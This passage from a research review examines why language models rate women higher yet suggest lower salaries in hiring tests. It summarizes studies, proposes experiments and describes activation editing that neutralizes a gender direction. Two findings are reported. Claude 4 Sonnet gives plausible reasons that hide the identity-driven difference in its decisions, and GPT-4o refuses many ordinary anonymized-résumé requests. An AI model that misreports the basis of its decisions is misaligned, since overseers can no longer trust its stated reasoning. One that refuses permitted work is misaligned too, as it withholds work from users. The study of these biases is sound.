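For the rating, the evaluator compares each candidate with their own group. A typical member of the group gets 6 out of 10, and every $3,000 above the group's expectation adds a point:

$$R_g = 6 + \frac{V_g - E_g}{3000}$$

Jacob is $3,000 above the expectation for men and gets a 7, while Emily is $6,000 above the expectation for women and gets an 8. An evaluator with only one stereotype can therefore give her the better rating and the lower offer.

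The theory is normally put in words, and this is only one way to turn it into arithmetic, but it makes some of the consequences easier to check. If $d$ is the difference between the two expectations, here $5,000, then

$$\text{pay gap} = (1-w)\,d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{rating gap} = \frac{w\,d}{3000}$$

A stronger stereotype widens both gaps. A more convincing résumé, which raises $w$, narrows the pay gap and widens the rating gap. In a job where the evaluator expects more of women than of men, $d$ is negative, so the man should get the higher rating and the lower salary.

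### When ratings and salaries favour the same person

People don't always split their judgements in this way. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) asked 127 science professors to assess the same application for a laboratory manager job, under either a man's or a woman's name. The professors rated the man as more competent and more hireable, and also chose a higher starting salary for him.

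These professors seem to have thought less of the woman's ability, as the shifting-standards model assumes. But she should then have received the higher rating by the arithmetic above, and she received the lower one. The professors apparently judged both applicants by the same standard. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this, since it attributes her lower chance of being hired to her lower competence ratings.

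A much larger replication also found no split, but its results favoured the woman. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* reports three experiments in which Honeycutt, Careem and colleagues used the original materials and found smaller biases, consistently in the opposite direction. According to *REVERSAL* (2025), written by one of the researchers, about 1,100 professors from 55 universities took part, compared with 127 from six in the original. One of the three experiments covered only biology, chemistry and physics, as the original had, so a different mix of fields can't explain the reversal.

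*REVERSAL* is a polemical account by a longstanding critic of bias research, but the replication has safeguards that the original study lacked. The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data, so it could not reject the paper because of the results. The four researchers also disagreed beforehand about what they would find, and two expected the original bias against women to reappear, at least in a weaker form.

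If the reversal extends to salary, as "consistently" implies, then ratings and pay moved together in both studies, favouring the man in 2012 and the woman in the replication. A defender of the theory could reasonably say that the professors in the replication didn't expect less of women and so had no lower standard to apply, but that doesn't explain the 2012 result.

*Gender and race effects on job candidate evaluation over time* (Watkins, 2022), a thesis supervised by Biernat, also found weaker effects than the theory predicts. Participants assessed an applicant in a male-dominated field after reading a résumé, then an interview, then a writing sample. Across all participants, hiring decisions and objective ratings showed little sign of gender bias. However, White participants judged a man with an average interview more favourably than a woman with the same interview. Shifting standards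 may therefore depend on who is judging and how ambiguous the evidence is, so it is risky to assume that language models shift their standards too.

### Could a language model shift its standards?

A model could pick up this behavior from its training text without having anything like a human expectation. That text includes references, appraisals and online discussions by people who may shift their own standards. If those people tend to write "outstanding" about women who earn $78,000 and "very good" about men who earn $80,000, a model can learn to continue text in the same way. Training on text like the comments and promotion scores from the Wall Street law firm would have this effect.

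Different standards would explain how a model can rate women higher yet suggest lower salaries for them, even if post-training did not treat the two questions differently. A high rating for Emily would also not be evidence that the model treats her as better than Jacob.

However, the theory predicts that when places are scarce, people will choose a man over a woman for something they associate with men. The models' choices mostly contradict this. Rozado's 22 models all preferred the woman in forced choices between two CVs, and so did the 20 post-trained models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested. In Gerszberg and colleagues' study, the models also hired women more often, even though they were told that spots were limited.

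The last of these results is the easiest to reconcile with the theory. The models saw one candidate at a time and could accept everyone, so their decisions were more like shortlisting, where a lower minimum standard would help women. But this reasoning doesn't apply to forced choices, where accepting the woman means rejecting the man.

A defender of this explanation could add that post-training pushes models to favour women strongly enough to override the stereotype in a direct comparison. That may be true, but it relies on the overcorrection explanation, and a push that strong could raise women's ratings by itself, which would leave little for shifting standards to explain.

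One result does seem to fit the theory. In Bai and colleagues' workshop test, GPT-4 tended to choose Ben over Julia to lead the management session, and it showed weaker stereotypes when it didn't have to compare people directly. So models may behave like the softball managers when they assign roles, though they don't when they compare CVs.

The pattern across occupations is harder to explain with this theory. If the theory is right, women's advantage in ratings should be greatest in male-dominated jobs, where people expect least of them, and should become a disadvantage in jobs that people associate with women. But in *JobFair*, men did worst in healthcare, where most workers are women, and An and colleagues found higher scores for women in both male- and female-dominated jobs. The theory fits these results only if the models apply lower standards to women even in jobs held mostly by women.

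Other results on pay also fit this explanation poorly. More information about a candidate should narrow the pay gap, but the gap widened when Nghiem and colleagues added a biography to a name and an occupation. If one stereotype causes both the rating gap and the pay gap, the two should also tend to appear in the same models. They mostly did not in Gerszberg and colleagues' study, although its tests could have missed small rating gaps.

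### Swapping the scales

A direct test of shifting standards in language models would have to measure the same judgement on both kinds of scale, and no published study seems to have done this. Gerszberg and colleagues' rating and pay questions differ in both topic and scale, so either difference could explain the opposite gaps.

To solve this, a researcher would add the two missing combinations, giving a model the same résumés under women's and men's names and asking four questions in separate queries. The table shows who should get the higher answer to each question if the scale causes the split, and who should if the topic does.

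| Question | If the scale matters | If the topic matters |
|---|---|---|
| How qualified is the candidate, from 1 to 10? | Woman | Woman |
| What would the candidate score on a standard test of job skills? | Man | Woman |
| How well should the employer pay the candidate, from 1 (very poorly) to 10 (very well)? | Woman | Man |
| What salary should the employer offer, in dollars? | Man | Man |

Existing studies cover only the first and last rows, where the two columns agree. To combine all four, the researcher could express each gap as the woman's answer minus the man's, in standard deviations, and calculate

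$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(G_{Q,\text{sub}} - G_{Q,\text{obj}}) + (G_{P,\text{sub}} - G_{P,\text{obj}})\big]$$

where $Q$ stands for qualifications, $P$ for pay, and "sub" and "obj" for the subjective and objective scales. Shifting standards would make $I$ clearly positive. If only the topic matters, $I$ should be close to zero.

The test-score question is the most informative of the four. A model could suggest a lower salary for Emily because it has learned that women earn less, but that pattern is no reason to predict a lower test score for her. If it rates her an 8 and Jacob a 7 but predicts that Jacob will do better on the test, the 8 must not represent stronger qualifications than the 7. If it predicts that Emily will do better, the 8 does represent stronger qualifications, and the lower salary must have some other cause.

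The researcher should use more than one objective measure, because a model might have learned how women and men tend to score on a particular kind of test. The researcher could also ask the model to estimate how many of 100 applicants would do the job better than the candidate, or how many weeks of training the candidate would need. The résumés should come from both male- and female-dominated occupations, because the theory predicts opposite results for jobs where people expect more of women.

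Slightly rewording the rating question would also test this explanation. If the question asks how qualified the candidate is "compared with all accountants, women and men", every candidate is rated by the same standard, and Emily's advantage should shrink or reverse. If it asks the model to compare her only with other women, her advantage should stay about the same, since under this explanation the model already makes that comparison.

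To test the prediction about scarce places, the researcher could ask a model to fill three vacancies from five women and five men with similarly strong résumés, shuffling the order and swapping the names between runs. In separate queries, the model would write a comment on each candidate. The results would match the softball study if the model wrote warmer comments about the women but gave more of the vacancies to the men.

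A researcher could also ask the model to translate words into numbers, as the students did in Biernat and Danaher's study. The researcher would leave out the résumé, tell the model that a manager had called Emily or Jacob "highly qualified", and ask for the candidate's likely test score. A lower score for Emily would mean that the model takes the same praise to indicate less ability in a woman. If so, an employer who used one model to summarize candidates and another to set salaries from those summaries could underpay women even if every summary was equally complimentary.

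## What changing the prompt, the name or the model reveals about the cause

Trying to remove a bias can also help show what causes it. Suppose a model hires Emily Carter more often than Jacob but offers her less, and a researcher adds a sentence about fairness to both the hiring question and the pay question. If the sentence pushes every answer towards women, Emily's lead in hiring will grow and her shortfall in pay will shrink. If a single low expectation of women causes both gaps and the sentence weakens it, both gaps will shrink. If only one gap changes, the two probably have separate causes.

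Most researchers who have tested remedies measured only hiring decisions or ratings. Gerszberg and colleagues measured pay as well.

### A diversity reminder and a request for reasons

Gerszberg and colleagues tested two additions to their plain prompt, a request for reasons and a line telling the model to uphold "our company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. Both worked best on pay, but neither reliably reduced bias, as measured by their p-value score, or consistently did better than the other.

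Asking the models for reasons cut hiring by 15 percent with gendered names and 26 percent with pronouns. When the prompt also contained the diversity line, the cuts were 40 and 34 percent, respectively. The effect of asking for reasons on the gender gap was inconsistent, since the p-value for hiring fell in seven of the 13 comparisons and rose in six.

The diversity line had a more consistent effect. With pronouns, GPT-3.5's p-value for hiring fell from 0.26 to about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. That test covers all three pronoun groups, so the gendered names allow a cleaner comparison of women with men. With names, the p-value fell from 0.012 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. These p-values don't show which group gained, but Gerszberg and colleagues write that almost all their hiring results favoured women, so the model probably moved further in women's favour.

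They can give a rough idea of the size of the change, because the number of answers stayed the same. If a model accepts a share $h$ of candidates and gives $n$ answers for each gender, then

$$\text{gap in hiring rates} \approx z\sqrt{\frac{2h(1-h)}{n}}$$

where $z$ is the test statistic that corresponds to the p-value. The table applies this to the gendered names, with $n$ = 3,000 and the assumption that every model accepts half the candidates. If a model accepted 90 percent instead, its gaps would be 40 percent smaller.

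| Model | p-value, plain prompt | p-value, diversity line | Gap, plain prompt (points) | Gap, diversity line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.012 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.2 | 12.2 |
| Llama "70B" | 0.13 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama 7B | 0.074 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama 13B | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Mistral | 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

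The gap grew in every model except Gemini, which had almost none to begin with, but some of the growth could come from a change in how many candidates the models accepted. A model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to favour women, so a prompt that makes it accept fewer candidates can reveal a preference it already had. This may have happened when Llama 7B had to give reasons and its p-value with pronouns fell from 1.0 to about 10⁻²².

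Across both sets of names, the diversity line lowered the p-value for the difference between women and men in 11 of 13 comparisons for hiring and 12 of 13 for ratings, but raised it in 10 of 13 for pay. So the answers for women and men mostly moved further apart on hiring and ratings, and slightly closer together on pay. Where women were ahead on hiring and ratings but behind on pay, as they usually were in this study, the line helped them on all three.

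That fits the overcorrection explanation, which proposes a general push in favour of women. It fits the shifting standards explanation less well, because if the reminder had weakened a low expectation of women, it should have reduced their lead in ratings as well as the pay gap. The evidence is only suggestive, since the comparisons share the same résumés and many of the changes were from one non-significant p-value to another.

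The improvement in pay was also small. All seven pay differences that were significant with the plain prompt remained significant with the diversity line, and the widest gap in the study occurred with that line.

In a larger study of pay, Keita and colleagues tested a senior expert persona with fairness training, which made little difference to the gap. This was the closest the study came to testing a fairness reminder, but the persona also had more experience and a different method of setting salaries, so the effect of the fairness training can't be isolated.

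### Telling the model to ignore the name, or removing it

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues tried a more direct instruction in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 60 résumés from the *JobFair* collection, half from finance and half from healthcare, in the standard Japanese format. They then put each résumé under 12 women's and 12 men's names, all with the surname Sato. Five models read the résumés in Japanese and scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

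The women's versions scored 0.16 points higher on average. The lead was largest for GPT-4o, at 0.38 standard deviations of the difference between matched versions, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.34), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.31) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.15). Llama 3.3 70B's lead of 0.07 was not statistically significant.

The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. Women still led by an average of 0.14 points. The estimated change was a drop of 0.023 points, with a margin of error from a drop of 0.068 to a rise of 0.021. The instruction may therefore have done nothing, or it may have removed up to about two-fifths of the lead. The researchers tested only one wording, so another might work better.

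This result counts against the idea that the high ratings are superficial. If a model rated women higher only because that seemed acceptable, it should have stopped when the prompt made ignoring gender the acceptable thing to do. A defender of the idea could reply that the habit is too automatic for an instruction to override, but then it is hard to call the habit superficial.

The pattern across jobs is evidence against the shifting-standards explanation. The models scored each résumé for two roles, and women's lead was largest for secretaries (0.26 standard deviations) and smallest for nurses (0.17), with doctors and finance managers in between. If the models were judging women against lower expectations, that lead should have been largest for doctors and managers. The models also rated women 0.14 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, which would be surprising if they were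 copying the preferences of Japanese employers, since women hold only about 11 percent of managerial positions in Japan.

The other remedy was a privacy filter that replaced the name with a placeholder. In the four models with usable results, this lowered women's lead from 0.139 points to 0.004. GPT-4o refused 42 percent of these requests, apparently because the placeholder conflicted with its safety filter, so Hoffstedde and colleagues excluded that model.

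The name was the only difference between the women's and men's prompts in this test, so removing it made them identical, and any remaining gap was noise. Removing the name would also close a pay gap, whatever its cause, because all four explanations require the model to know the candidate's gender. The test therefore can't show why a model treats women and men differently. Removing names may still be a useful safeguard for an employer, although real résumés can reveal gender in other ways.

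### Anti-bias instructions in a realistic setting

An instruction that works in a simple test can also fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real IT résumés under names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder about discrimination law to a long statement of fairness principles. One explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

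With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10 percent. With these changes, interview rates were consistently higher for women than for men and for Black candidates than for white ones, by up to 12 percentage points. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

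Models can evidently favour women without a reminder about diversity. The passages on the value of varied backgrounds in Meta's description of its culture might have acted like Gerszberg and colleagues' diversity line, but gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages. Similar gaps also appeared with a description of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

Part of the change may again be due to the models accepting fewer candidates. The four open models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of candidates in the simple setting, but between 40 and 83 percent in the realistic one. The anti-bias instructions may have looked effective in the simple setting partly because the models accepted nearly everyone.

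These results are further evidence against the surface-answer account, because adding ordinary details about an employer strengthened the models' preference for women. But every prompt still included the anti-bias instruction, which was a clear cue that fairness was at stake.

Asking for reasoning helped only in some cases. With the Meta description, it removed the racial gap in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap came back when the researchers added the demand for top candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected almost everyone.

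The models' reasoning also did not reveal the cause. Karvonen and Marks searched it for mentions of race or gender in conditions where the decisions were biased, and found none. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that her 20 years of experience outweighed her résumé's poor formatting. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, citing the outdated format and his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

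Arcuschin and colleagues later found the same kind of omission in other models and tasks, so the reasons that Gerszberg and colleagues requested probably would not have explained the double standard. A model can give a plausible reason for either decision, and only comparing the two versions shows that something else made the difference.

### Neutralising gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy was to change how the model represents gender while it reads. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer, so that moving along it makes the text register as more female or more male. The researchers found and neutralised such a direction in four steps:

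1. They gave the model short, artificial decision scenarios, some about women and some about men, and averaged its activations for each group at every layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its normal spread, so that a few highly variable numbers would not dominate. They then rescaled the result to a length of 1 to get the gender direction, $\mathbf{u}$.
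3. They measured how far along this direction each group's average lay, and took the midpoint, $b$, as neutral.
4. When the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint at every layer and every position in the text.

If $\mathbf{v}$ stands for the original activations, the new ones are

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is the position along the gender direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that texts about women average −1 and texts about men average 3, so the midpoint is 1. Emily's résumé might start at −1.2 and Jacob's at 2.8. The edit moves both to 1 and leaves everything at right angles to the gender direction as it was. The researchers did the same for race at the same time.

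They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so they could use it only on the four open models.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. Most of the models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

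However, the edit may have changed more than the models' response to race and gender. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But even if the race and gender gaps were both 12 points, and the edit closed them by raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group, the average would rise by only about 12 points. The 13.5-point increase suggests that the edit also had some other effect.

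Karvonen and Marks did not test pay, but their edit might well carry over to a salary question. The directions came from artificial scenarios but still worked on real résumés, and the race direction worked even when only a college affiliation hinted at a candidate's race. The edit might not remove the whole pay gap that Keita and colleagues found, because much of that gap came from words such as "empathetic" and "decisive". Karvonen and Marks did not aim to erase every association with gender, so a model could still put a higher value on a "decisive" candidate after the edit.

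### What each explanation predicts

Born and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't show where the gap in salary advice comes from. They list pre-training data, post-training, system prompts and the way models sample their answers as possible sources. To find out more, they suggest comparing versions of a model from different stages of training or studying its internal workings. The table shows what the four explanations predict for such tests and for three changes to the questions.

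| Test | Overcorrection | Implicit bias | Copying the labour market | Different standards | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare pay gaps in matched pre-trained and post-trained models | Women get less before post-training, and it changes this little | Women get less before post-training, and it changes this little | Women get less before post-training, by about the market gap | Women get less before post-training, but already get higher ratings | Not for pay; Wang, Shen and Thaler ran it for hiring |
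| Add a fairness cue to the pay question | Pay gap narrows | Pay gap narrows if the cue makes the model treat pay as a fairness question | Little change, unless the model stops forecasting and starts recommending | Pay gap narrows only if women's lead in ratings does too | Partly, by Gerszberg and colleagues and Keita and colleagues |
| Supply a fixed salary band | Women still get less within the band | Women still get less within the band | Pay gap mostly closes | Women still get less within the band | No |
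| Swap subjective and objective scales | Women lead on ability and trail on pay, whatever the scale | The same, though women may trail on unfamiliar questions about ability | Women lead on ability and trail on pay, whatever the scale | Women lead on subjective scales and trail on objective ones | No |
| Remove gender information inside the model | Both gaps close | Both gaps close | Both gaps close | Both gaps close | For interviews, by Karvonen and Marks; not for pay |

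The salary band and the swapped scales are the most useful tests, because in each, one of the four explanations predicts a different result from the other three. A band pulls all the salaries closer together, so a smaller pay gap would count as evidence only if it shrank by more than the overall spread of salaries did.

Tests of pay do little to separate overcorrection from implicit bias, because the two explanations differ mainly in what they predict about hiring. Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts are better evidence on that point.

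Removing gender completely can't separate the explanations, but removing part of it might. A researcher could multiply the correction in the formula by a number and raise that number gradually from 0 to 1. If one low expectation causes both the higher ratings and the lower pay, the two gaps should shrink at the same rate, but if they have separate causes, one could disappear well before the other. The researcher could also edit only the later layers, where Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training did most to make the label "female" count in a candidate's favour. If the overcorrection explanation is right, this should reduce women's lead in hiring more than it reduces the pay gap.

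Adding a fairness cue is the easiest test to repeat on current models. A researcher would add a one-sentence cue to the hiring, rating and pay questions for the same résumés, and report the gaps in percentage points, rating points and dollars instead of p-values. Because ordinary company details changed the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, a second set of prompts should instead include an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about the office car park. Any effect of the fairness cue would then be the difference in the gaps between the two sets.
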